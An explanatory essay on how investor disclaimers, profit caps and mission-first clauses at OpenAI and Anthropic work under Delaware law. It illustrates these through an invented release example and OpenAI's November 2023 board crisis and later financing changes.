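# Investor disclaimers and mission-first clauses in the financing of AI companies

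## What conflict are these clauses meant to settle?

Some companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have raised money from investors while stating in writing that a public mission comes before returns. An investor disclaimer warns investors in writing that they may earn nothing and that the company does not owe them a profit. A mission-first clause is a term in a company's governing documents that ranks its stated mission above returns to investors. The best-known examples come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. OpenAI once told investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a body of financially disinterested trustees, the right to elect some of its directors.

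The sums at stake are large. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. It created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its models, and Microsoft's investment grew from $1 billion to more than $13 billion by 2024, according to Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Before ringing the opening bell, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of the company's "obsession with safety".

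### Who has a claim on the company

Before offering shares to the public, a company must give investors a prospectus, which it files on Form S-1 in the United States. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In its 93 pages of risk factors, the company also said that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

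Anyone who believes this about a product they are building has a moral reason to be careful with it. The duty not to endanger is the moral duty not to impose serious risk on people who have not accepted that risk, and it applies even without a signed agreement. Philosophers call such duties general obligations because people have them simply as moral agents, while role-related obligations come with a job or position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of a defense attorney who learns from a client where a body lies. The attorney may have a general obligation to tell the family and a role-related obligation to keep the client's confidence.

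Because of their role, company directors owe the corporation and its stockholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. Care means informing themselves and deliberating before they decide. Loyalty means serving the corporation and its stockholders ahead of themselves or any third party. A director who gives up stockholders' money to protect strangers may have put someone else's interests first, even without taking anything for personal gain.

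Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the pressure with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. He told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their fiduciary duties, because the offer was so far above their advisers' estimate of the company's value.

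The sale of a company is an extreme case, though. American courts give directors wide discretion in everyday decisions, and a board that delays a product for safety can usually explain that an accident would hurt stockholders too. The duties conflict when directors know that caution will cost stockholders money even in the long run.

### Why Delaware, and why the type of company matters

American courts generally apply the law of the state that chartered a company to disputes about what its managers owe its owners. For both companies that state is Delaware, although both are headquartered in California. Delaware offers two relevant legal forms, which differ in how much of a manager's duty the parties can remove by agreement.

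An operating agreement is the contract that governs a limited liability company (LLC) and sets its managers' duties to its owners, who are called members. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, the agreement may expand, restrict or eliminate those duties, including fiduciary duties. It may not eliminate the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which stops one side from using gaps in the contract to cheat the other out of what they agreed. In *Contractually Reimposing Fiduciary Duties in an LLC Operating Agreement*, the law firm Weil explains that if the agreement is silent on duties, courts hold managers to the duties of loyalty and care from corporate law. Weil also describes a Delaware decision suggesting that parties who waive fiduciary duties in one clause can restore them in another.

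A corporation is less flexible. Its charter, or certificate of incorporation, is its highest internal legal document. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the business or directs its management, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. A charter can protect directors from personal liability for some breaches of duty, but not for disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct or knowing violations of law, as the law review article *Cooking Caremark* explains. *Director and Officer Protections*, from the law firm Stradley Ronon, describes a lawyer who misread such a provision as a waiver of all fiduciary duties. On that reading, a director could have passed the company's confidential information to the investor who employed him.

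Delaware also offers a variant, the public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must balance the interests of stockholders, the interests of those affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI's for-profit arm became one in October 2025.

Under either form, a company can remove the conflict by drafting only if it changes the duties owed to investors. The LLC statute lets the parties rewrite duties owed to the company, to its members and to others whom the agreement binds. A person who might die in an AI catastrophe is none of these. Investors can agree to be owed less because they take part in the deal, but the public has agreed to nothing, so no operating agreement or charter can waive the duty not to endanger the public.

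### A dilemma of the company's own making

On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a conflict between duties is a genuine moral dilemma only if the agent ought to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Plato's case of the borrowed weapon fails the last condition. Someone who has borrowed a weapon ought to return it, but not while its owner is out of his mind, because protecting people from harm matters more.

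An AI company should likewise put lives ahead of dividends when a terrible harm is likely. But companies deal with small probabilities and uncertain benefits, and nearly every useful product puts somebody at some risk. When the risk is low enough, a promise to people who invested their savings starts to matter.

Philosophers separate dilemmas that the world imposes from those that agents bring on themselves. The standard example of the second sort is a person who knowingly makes two promises that conflict. That account assumes the agent did something wrong in creating the conflict, which is open to dispute for a company that raises money to do useful work. A slightly wider definition fits better: a self-imposed dilemma is a conflict of duties that an agent faces because of commitments it chose to make. Nobody forced these companies to build systems they describe as dangerous, and nobody forced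 them to pay for the work with investors' money. (Some founders would answer that others would have built the systems anyway. That may be a good reason for making the commitments, but they still chose to make them.)

Philosophers disagree about what to say once such a dilemma has arisen. Alan Donagan held that self-imposed dilemmas are possible but reveal no deep flaw in moral theory, since they result from people breaking the rules. Thomas Hill replied that morality has to tell people how to act rightly from now on, however they got into trouble. On either view, it is easiest to deal with a conflict between promises before making the second one. If a company tells investors "we will work for your return, except where the mission requires otherwise," it does not break its promise when it later gives up revenue for the mission's sake, because the promise never covered that case. Donagan thought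 that all moral rules have tacit conditions of this kind, and a mission-first clause puts the condition in writing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two problems with ranking duties in advance as a general theory of ethics. First, it isn't credible that one moral rule always outranks another, because avoiding a mild harm may matter less than keeping a solemn promise. Second, a single rule can require two incompatible actions, as when someone can save either of two people but not both. The first problem is less serious for a company, since investors can agree to a ranking that no moral theory would impose. The second is just as serious for a company, because "benefit humanity" could be a reason both to release a medical model today and to hold it back, and placing that mission above profit doesn't settle which to do.

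### An invented example

Suppose an AI company has finished a model that would earn $4 billion if released now. The company estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that releasing it now would cause a catastrophe. Six more months of safety work would cut that chance to 1 in 10,000. These figures are invented.

In the worst case for investors, a rival captures the market during the delay and the whole $4 billion is lost. The delay still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 9 in 10,000. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, expected deaths fall from 1,000 to 100, at a cost of about $4.4 million per expected death avoided. If it would kill ten million, the cost is about $440,000 per expected death avoided.

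Stockholders, by contrast, can lose no more than the value of their shares. Say the company is worth $1 trillion and a catastrophe would wipe it out. The extra 9 in 10,000 risk from releasing now gives stockholders an expected loss of $900 million, against a gain of $4 billion. If they consider only the value of their shares, they should want the release unless the company is worth more than about $4.4 trillion. Most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, and insurance might not cover it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, as Nolan reported, that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

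The real decision is less clear for two reasons. Stockholders are also members of the public, and many of them might prefer to wait. The 1 in 1,000 is also the company's own estimate of a probability nobody can measure precisely, and the people who produce it work for a business that earns $4 billion if the estimate is low enough.

### Warnings, priority rules and control arrangements

Companies have tried several remedies, often in the same document, and it is easy to credit one with the work of another.

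Investors who have been warned that they may earn nothing can hardly be surprised if the company waits and the $4 billion is lost. But a warning does not set out what the directors must do on release day, and they could release the model without contradicting it. It also reaches only the people who might buy shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic tells everyone else little about the risks to them. Statements of good intent can be just as weak. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but Ortutay notes that it was not legally binding.

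A company uses a priority rule to settle which duty prevails. A mission-first clause is a priority rule. If the mission requires six more months of work, the company must give up the $4 billion. A PBC director's duty to balance the three interests listed earlier is not a priority rule unless the charter ranks them. Even under a firm ranking, someone must decide whether the mission requires the delay, and a chief executive who sincerely believes that the world needs the model now could release it without breaking the rule.

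Much therefore depends on control arrangements, which determine who decides. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes a launch much like the invented one. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief foresees a shortfall in the quarter's results. Sharma asks who can insist on the delay, and whether it would stand if the chief executive objected. Sharma reports that at Anthropic the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether risk assessments and the resulting release plans are adequate, although the board and the Trust must also approve in some cases.

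A company can instead give power to a mission guardian, a person or body meant to protect its mission rather than its investors' returns. The Trust is the leading example. But giving a guardian the decision doesn't determine the outcome, since the guardian might consider the same 1 in 1,000 chance and approve the release.

As long as safety costs a company little, outsiders cannot tell which of these devices affect its decisions. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

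### Dissolving the dilemma or relocating it

A clause *dissolves* the dilemma if, once it is in force, no two binding duties can conflict. Binding duties include moral ones as well as those a court would enforce. A clause can fall short of this demanding standard even if the company usually does the right thing or investors rarely sue. In the release example, the clause would meet the standard only if waiting could not breach any duty the directors owe investors, and following the clause could not breach any duty they owe the public.

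A clause *relocates* the dilemma if the conflict returns somewhere else. It may return between other parties, as when trustees must block the release to protect the mission while executives must deliver the model they have promised to customers. Either group could do its duty, but not both. The conflict may also return later, if the company waits this year, runs short of cash, and has to accept new investors who insist on a different ranking. Or it may return as a dispute over what the mission requires, with one camp pointing to the 1 in 1,000 and the other to the patients the model could help during those six months.

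A clause also settles nothing if no one can enforce it or if the people it restrains can delete it.

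## What did OpenAI's investors agree to?

In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, a limited partnership called OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business while limited partners contribute money and stay out of management. OpenAI LP's limited partners were its investors and employees. The original nonprofit controlled the partnership by owning its general partner, OpenAI GP LLC.

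OpenAI (2019) announced that the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter, the statement of principles it had published the year before. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that this obligation came first, even if it cost them "some or all of their financial stake". For example, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritize, even if investors then received nothing.

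OpenAI backed this ranking with limits on directors' financial stakes and votes. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including every decision about paying investors.

OpenAI later added an LLC beneath the partnership, and Microsoft invested in that company. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, explain that OpenAI GP LLC managed the LLC too, which left the nonprofit's board in control of both businesses. They also see a tax reason for the design. A charity that goes into business with private investors can risk its tax exemption, and a federal appeals court has treated such ventures more favorably when the charity keeps control. In its tax filings, OpenAI described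 a partnership agreement that put the charity's purposes ahead of the other participants' profits, so the mission-first clause helped protect the exemption as well as the mission.

### The cap on returns

OpenAI let its first-round investors earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment would have to generate $1 billion before the cap made any difference. It also reported that some people worried OpenAI might end up no different from other AI start-ups.

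The multiple of 100 applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each partner and expected later caps to be lower. Microsoft was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019). It invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, as Quartz (2026) reported from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. (Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018.)

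The best public guide to Microsoft's cap is a memo that its managers sent to its board in January 2023. The memo gave a "target redemption amount" of $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion invested, California Insider reported. The amount was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, according to GeekWire. Four increases would bring it to about $191 billion, or nearly 15 times the investment, before any adjustment for inflation. A cap that rises this fast does little to limit returns, because few investments grow by 20% a year for long. OpenAI removed Microsoft's cap in the restructuring of October 2025.

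Even a fixed cap may do little to change how investors behave. Weiss points out in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that large technology companies often invest to get early access to a technology or to build a market for their own products. They can also profit from commercial dealings with the start-up, which a cap on investment returns doesn't limit. For example, Quartz reported that a Microsoft executive testified the company had collected roughly $9.5 billion in revenue through its relationship with OpenAI.

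Weiss adds that a cap could make investors less willing to pay for safety. An investor who can gain little more from a rise in the company's value has less reason to give up income today to make the company safer and more valuable later. That seems right for an investor close to the cap. But a cap of 100 times the original investment would hardly affect an early backer until OpenAI had become enormously valuable, and until then the backer would have the same reasons as any other investor to want more profit.

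### The notice, sentence by sentence

OpenAI combined its investor disclaimer and its mission-first clause in a single notice. An early version appears in a term sheet (a summary of proposed investment terms) that chief executive Sam Altman emailed to Musk in August 2018. The term sheet became a trial exhibit, and Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes the large purple warning box at the top. By 2023 OpenAI's website carried a similar notice from the operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, the company in which Microsoft held its stake.

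The table goes through the website's version and compares it with the cover of another OpenAI agreement from April 2023, that of the investment vehicle Aestas, LLC.

| Sentence in the website's notice | Effect | On the Aestas cover? |
|---|---|---|
| The investment is high-risk | Warns | No |
| Investors could lose their capital and see no return | Warns | No |
| It would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation" | Advises | No |
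| The company exists to advance the nonprofit's mission | Sets the purpose | Yes |
| The duty to the mission and the OpenAI Charter takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit | Alters duties | Yes |
| The company may never make a profit, and has no obligation to | First half warns, second half alters duties | Yes |
| The company may reinvest all its cash flow without any obligation to members | Alters duties | Yes |

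The two warnings about risk are conventional, and even a start-up whose directors owe investors full fiduciary duties might include them. They could help OpenAI against an investor who claimed to have been promised a return, but they don't give managers any new powers.

The donation sentence is stranger. OpenAI explained it by saying that money might have an uncertain role after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". (The definition appears in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, an appeal to state officials about OpenAI's later restructuring.) Investors usually worry that a company will fail, but OpenAI was warning them that its success might make their profits irrelevant.

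The sentence only advises investors on how to think of the investment. The headline on the German technology site heise, *Investments are donations*, goes further than OpenAI's notice. A donor gives the money away, while OpenAI's investors kept a contractual right to a share of profits, up to their caps. Microsoft did not plan as a donor would. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) quotes testimony from its chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk". Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, was also unmoved by the wording in 2018. In an email in an updated version of Field's list, he called the proposal a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and doubted that anyone could present its investors as indifferent to returns.

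The precedence sentence is the actual mission-first clause. It ranks the mission above "any obligation to generate a profit" but mentions no other obligation, so an investor could still argue that managers must keep honest accounts or make payments the agreement already requires. The clause also incorporates the principles of the OpenAI Charter, which include technical leadership as well as long-term safety, so a manager who wanted to move quickly could find some support in it too.

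In the next sentence, OpenAI warned that it "may never make a profit," which would be true of almost any young company, and added that it was "under no obligation to do so." Because of that second clause, investors can't argue that managers broke a promise by passing up revenue.

The freedom to reinvest applies to money the company has already earned. Without it, members of a very profitable company might argue that managers were hoarding cash that belonged to the members. The permission is broad but limited to research, development and "related expenses". That plainly includes buying more computing power, but not giving the cash to an unrelated charity or to the managers.

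### The agreement of Aestas, LLC

Aestas held stakes in OpenAI for its members, who included employees. In a letter to departing staff, OpenAI referred to units that Aestas and a related management company had granted them, and listed OpenAI Holdings, LP as one of Aestas's former names. The "Important" notice on the cover of Aestas, LLC's 2023 operating agreement omits the sentence about viewing an investment in the spirit of a donation and the two warnings before it. Members lost no rights as a result, because the omitted sentences had never changed anyone's duties and OpenAI kept all those that did.

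The website's notice lets the company reinvest its own cash flow. The Aestas notice also covers the cash flow of OpenAI Global. Profits had to pass through more than one company before they reached a member of Aestas, and a company at either level could keep the money without giving the member a claim to it.

The wording had also changed since 2019. The early partnership paperwork, which Aprill and colleagues quote, gives the general partner the duty to the mission and the freedom to reinvest. The Aestas agreement gives both to "the Company". The change may have been routine, since an LLC has no general partner. But a company's freedom to forgo profit is not quite the same as its manager's freedom from fiduciary duties to members. Weil's account of Delaware law implies that a court would look for words in the agreement that address the manager's own duties.

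Those words are probably in Section 6.4, which the notice cites for details. The public knows that section mainly through descriptions of the arrangement. Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from lawyers and a former OpenAI employee, noted that OpenAI's LLC operating agreement was not publicly available. Its signatories nevertheless described the agreement as changing fiduciary duties by contract to put the mission and the OpenAI Charter first. The 2018 term sheet stated more bluntly that the fiduciary duties of the nonprofit's board "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners".

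Both descriptions suggest that investors could not insist on profit. Neither shows whether OpenAI GP LLC, as manager, still owed members some duty of loyalty, such as a duty not to enrich itself at their expense. That would depend on the exact text.

Other terms of the Aestas agreement gave members few ways to respond to a decision they disliked. Members needed the company's consent to transfer an interest, whereas stockholders in a public company can sell if they think the directors care too little about profit. Withdrawing also required consent, which the company could refuse in its "sole and absolute discretion", and a member who withdrew had no right to a payout. When the manager organized a sale of units, it set the price and chose who could take part. Former members who failed to sign a general release of claims within 60 days lost all their units.

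Under these terms, a member who objected to how OpenAI applied the mission-first clause could neither demand profits nor easily leave. The terms are not evidence that OpenAI was guarding its mission, because private companies often restrict employees' shares. Altman signed the agreement for OpenAI GP LLC as manager, and again for the members, for whom OpenAI GP LLC held a power of attorney.

### What Delaware law leaves in place

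An LLC agreement cannot remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, but the extent of the covenant's protection depends on what the parties agreed to. Investors who accepted that OpenAI could reinvest all its cash cannot use the covenant to demand a dividend.

Investors might be able to challenge conduct that the agreement never contemplated. Suppose managers bought computing power at ten times the market price from a company one of them secretly owned. The managers could call this a "related expense" of research. Investors could reply that they had agreed to fund OpenAI's mission and that no reasonable person would have read the clause as permission to loot the company. The investors would have a good chance in court, even if the agreement had removed every fiduciary duty.

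Weiss doubts that OpenAI needed an LLC for any of this, because courts already give corporate directors wide discretion. Investors can also promise in advance not to sue. In any case, investors rarely sue the directors of venture-backed start-ups, because Silicon Valley investors worry about their reputations.

That accurately describes most decisions. But when caution costs investors money even in the long run, a corporate director would have to give a doubtful reason or hope that nobody sued, while OpenAI's managers could give the real reason. A promise not to sue would not have the same effect, because managers would still have a duty to investors even though investors could not enforce it.

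### The technology that Microsoft could not license

Microsoft was OpenAI's commercial partner as well as its investor, and it examined OpenAI's governance before investing. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that the capped-profit structure was "surprising and interesting" and unlike anything he had seen, GeekWire reported.

Under the partnership announced in 2019, Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercializing technology short of AGI. The license excluded AGI, so OpenAI had not sold Microsoft the technology it considered most important. This protected the mission in a different way from the precedence clause, which gives managers a rule for choosing between the mission and profit.

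OpenAI gave its nonprofit's board the power to decide when the company had reached AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that a declaration would have ended Microsoft's access. The board's power was therefore worth many billions of dollars, but its use depended on a vague definition. People can reasonably disagree about which work is "economically valuable" and about what it takes to outperform humans at most of it. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration if it wanted to be free of Microsoft, which would have had reason to dispute one.

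The exclusion also did not necessarily apply to dangerous models. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might perform poorly at most jobs, in which case Microsoft's license would have covered it. In 2019 OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would withhold even technology short of AGI if licensing it would harm the mission.

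In October 2025, the two companies renegotiated the term to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration that OpenAI has reached AGI, although Transformer found it unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would use. Microsoft would reportedly keep receiving about 20% of OpenAI's revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. An outside panel is harder for OpenAI to influence than its own board, which may make an opportunistic declaration less likely. The nonprofit's board can also no longer end Microsoft's rights on its own judgment.

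In 2026 the companies changed the partnership again, making Microsoft's license non-exclusive and allowing OpenAI to offer its products through any cloud provider, according to GeekWire. Improve the News (2026), which publishes opposing partisan accounts of the same events, carried an accusation that OpenAI had also removed the AGI clause by the time jury selection began in Musk's case. The accusation appears in an account hostile to OpenAI, which gives no contract language.

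### The release example under OpenAI's terms

Suppose the managers of an LLC with a notice like OpenAI's delay a hypothetical $4 billion model for six more months of safety work, and a rival captures the market.

Managers could delay without breaching a duty to investors, and an investor who sued would struggle to identify a broken promise. The company had no obligation to make a profit, so losing one would not be a breach. A claim of disloyalty would conflict with the precedence clause, which required managers to put the mission first in this situation. The implied covenant would not help the investor, because investors had agreed in writing that the mission might cost them money.

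However, the managers would need to be delaying the model for the sake of the mission. If they held it back because they had secretly invested in the rival, the notice would give them little protection. Carelessness is harder to judge, because managers who never read the safety team's report might still have breached a duty of care, unless Section 6.4 removed it.

The operating agreement doesn't cover everything that OpenAI might owe Microsoft. Microsoft took its stake subject to the precedence clause, but any contract it has as a customer is separate. If OpenAI had promised to deliver the model by a fixed date, with no exception for safety, Microsoft could claim damages for late delivery even though it had no claim as an investor. According to Brockman's account of the 2019 terms, OpenAI avoided making such a promise.

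The profit cap could change who bears the loss. If every investor had already reached the cap, further profits would belong to the nonprofit, so the nonprofit alone would lose the $4 billion from the delay. It could have spent that money on safety research or on sharing the benefits of AI. Even directors with no personal stake would then have a reason to want the release, and they could not use the precedence clause to decide, since both releasing and delaying would serve the mission.

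Suppose instead that the managers release the model at once. Investors would have no reason to object, and the public had no rights under the operating agreement. The nonprofit could step in, because it controlled the manager. If its board failed to act, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could hold the directors to the charity's purpose, as Not For Private Gain argued. The agreement permitted OpenAI to wait, but only the people who controlled the nonprofit could make sure it did. Its board found it hard to overrule Altman in November 2023, when it fired him and he returned as CEO within days.

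## Did the clause hold when OpenAI was tested?

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had six members: Altman, Brockman (the chair), chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. On Friday, November 17, Altman joined a video call with every other director except Brockman and learned that he was losing his job as chief executive and his board seat. The Harvard scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) recount in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that Microsoft, which held 49% of OpenAI Global, heard about the decision only moments beforehand.

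The board gave its reason the same day. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in doing their job. The directors added that OpenAI "was deliberately structured to advance our mission" and that its independent directors held no equity. They did not mention any product or safety risk.

Brockman resigned in protest, and chief technology officer Mira Murati became interim chief executive. Over the weekend Microsoft, the venture firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's senior managers pressed the board to take Altman back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, accused the directors of violating their fiduciary duties and told them it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

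On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that removing Altman was the "only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft then hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing.

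The board agreed to rehire Altman on November 21. Only one of the directors who had removed him, D'Angelo, kept a seat. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings, and Altman rejoined the board the following March.

### Was this a dispute about the mission?

Fried and Reiter believe the directors acted at least partly because they thought Altman was commercializing products too hastily and secretively, which could create safety risks. They cite reports that Altman clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

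The law firm WilmerHale reached a different conclusion after reviewing more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI released, the firm found that the directors made the decision because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. A committee of the reshaped board commissioned the review, and outsiders can't check from a summary how the firm weighed the evidence.

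Later testimony supports the account of lost trust. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, McCauley described "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* recounts that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote.

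But trust and safety are hard to separate here. McCauley also testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the for-profit business, at a time when she expected the stakes for safety to rise. Directors who can't trust what the chief executive tells them can't know whether the company is putting its mission first, so the board could have had a mission-related reason to remove Altman without objecting to any particular product.

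In November 2023, the board made a decision that its investors hated, cited the mission as its authority, and then had to enforce the decision. This still differed from the release example, because the board did not order a costly delay for safety's sake.

### Could the investors have sued?

Some investors looked into legal action. Mathews (2023), in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*, named Khosla Ventures, Tiger Global, Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and a16z among the firms whose money was at risk. Most had invested that April by buying existing holders' shares in a $300 million tender offer that valued OpenAI at $29 billion. They had bought a share of future profits but no control over the company. One person familiar with the discussions expected several firms to help pay for a lawsuit, but nobody could yet explain what it would allege.

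Lawyers doubted that investors could sue successfully. In *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO’s abrupt firing*, Tong, Hu and Godoy quoted Minor Myers, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, who said the structure left "nobody exactly who is in the seat of an injured investor". Paul Weitzel of the University of Nebraska thought that using an LLC might further insulate the nonprofit's directors. Even if investors found a way to sue, he expected a "weak case", because the law gives companies wide latitude to make business decisions that backfire, and he cited Apple's firing of Steve Jobs as an example.

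The Apple comparison also suggests that OpenAI's directors did not need a mission-first clause to dismiss their chief executive, since ordinary boards often do the same. The clause mattered more for the reply to Kwon. Directors of an ordinary corporation could hardly defend letting the business collapse for humanity's sake, but every investor in OpenAI had accepted that the mission came first.

Kwon's accusation was stronger as a complaint about the duty of care, which nonprofit directors also owe. WilmerHale found that the board had rushed, given key stakeholders no warning, made no full inquiry, and denied Altman a chance to respond. It still concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but added that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. These are lawyers' opinions, not a court's ruling, but they all suggest that the directors were fairly safe from their investors.

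### Why the board gave in anyway

Altman later said on a podcast, in remarks that came up at the trial, that the board "had the legal ability to fire me" but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called its own kind of governance failure. The directors could be defeated without anyone breaking the operating agreement. California Insider reported that Altman clarified under questioning that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors.

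The clause limited what investors could demand. Employees had also accepted in writing that the mission came before their financial stake, but the clause did not oblige them to keep working at OpenAI if they thought the board had made a terrible mistake.

Many employees also had money at risk. OpenAI was arranging another tender offer, in which employees could sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, nearly three times April's figure. Mathews reported that the sale would probably not go ahead without Altman. Anyone hoping to sell therefore had a strong reason to want him back, whatever they thought of the board's concerns.

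The 747 people who signed the letter did not necessarily do so for the money. In the letter, as quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". An employee with no stake to sell could have believed that, and the board had given staff very little explanation to counter that view.

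Microsoft made the threat credible by promising a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted one. It had accepted as an investor that the mission came first, but it was still free to hire whomever it liked. Of the investors, only Microsoft could profit from OpenAI's collapse as well as from its survival. A mass move to Microsoft could have left the venture firms with stakes in a company without employees.

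That left the directors with a poor choice. If they held firm, nearly all of OpenAI's researchers might leave for a company over which the nonprofit had no control. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the letter, warned that there would be "no OpenAI left to govern", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. If they gave in, they would keep the nonprofit's formal authority over OpenAI but lose most of the people who had just tried to use it. (Fried and Reiter argue that the firing damaged the directors' own mission, a claim that bears on whether investors should be able to remove such guardians.)

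A board that ordered six more months of safety work on a $4 billion model would have the same weakness, since it would need the company's engineers to do the work. The order might survive if the directors explained it well, had a successor ready and kept part of the staff on their side. The directors of 2023 did none of this, and WilmerHale found that they had not expected to destabilize the company. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a mission-first clause doesn't give a board practical power, but weaker evidence that a better-prepared board would also lose.

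### How later investors changed the terms

OpenAI's next big financing put a different kind of pressure on the clause. In late 2024 the company raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. It reportedly promised the new investors that it would become a public benefit corporation within two years. If it failed, it would have to repay the money plus 9% interest, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*. Two years of interest at that rate would come to about $1.2 billion.

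Investors who can demand their money back with interest are not investing in the spirit of a donation. The promise of repayment also bypassed the mission-first clause without amending it. The clause put the mission ahead of profit but not ahead of debts, so OpenAI's managers could not have refused to repay on the grounds that safety research was a better use of the money.

Fried and Reiter report that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, similarly made new funding depend on OpenAI replacing its capped-profit company with a for-profit corporation that had no cap. SoftBank could withhold money that OpenAI was counting on, whereas the 2024 investors could threaten to take back money it might already have spent.

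New investors could bargain away a priority that earlier ones had accepted because the clause bound only people who had agreed to it. SoftBank owed OpenAI nothing until it invested, so it could set conditions for investing, and OpenAI could accept them or look for money elsewhere.

The mission also did not clearly require OpenAI to refuse. Its managers could reason that the mission depended on building the most advanced AI, which took computing power that only investors could pay for. OpenAI's lawyers argued along these lines at the trial, saying the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026). By that reasoning, managers who put the mission first could agree to weaken the protections around it. The people making this argument may sincerely believe it, which makes it hard for anyone inside the company to resist.

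Earlier investors had no reason to object to removing the cap either. Suppose an investor put in $100 million with a cap of ten times that amount, and their share of the profits eventually came to $3 billion. Under the cap, the investor would keep $1 billion and the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. Without the cap, the investor would keep all $3 billion. The nonprofit's consent is the one that matters because it loses money from the change.

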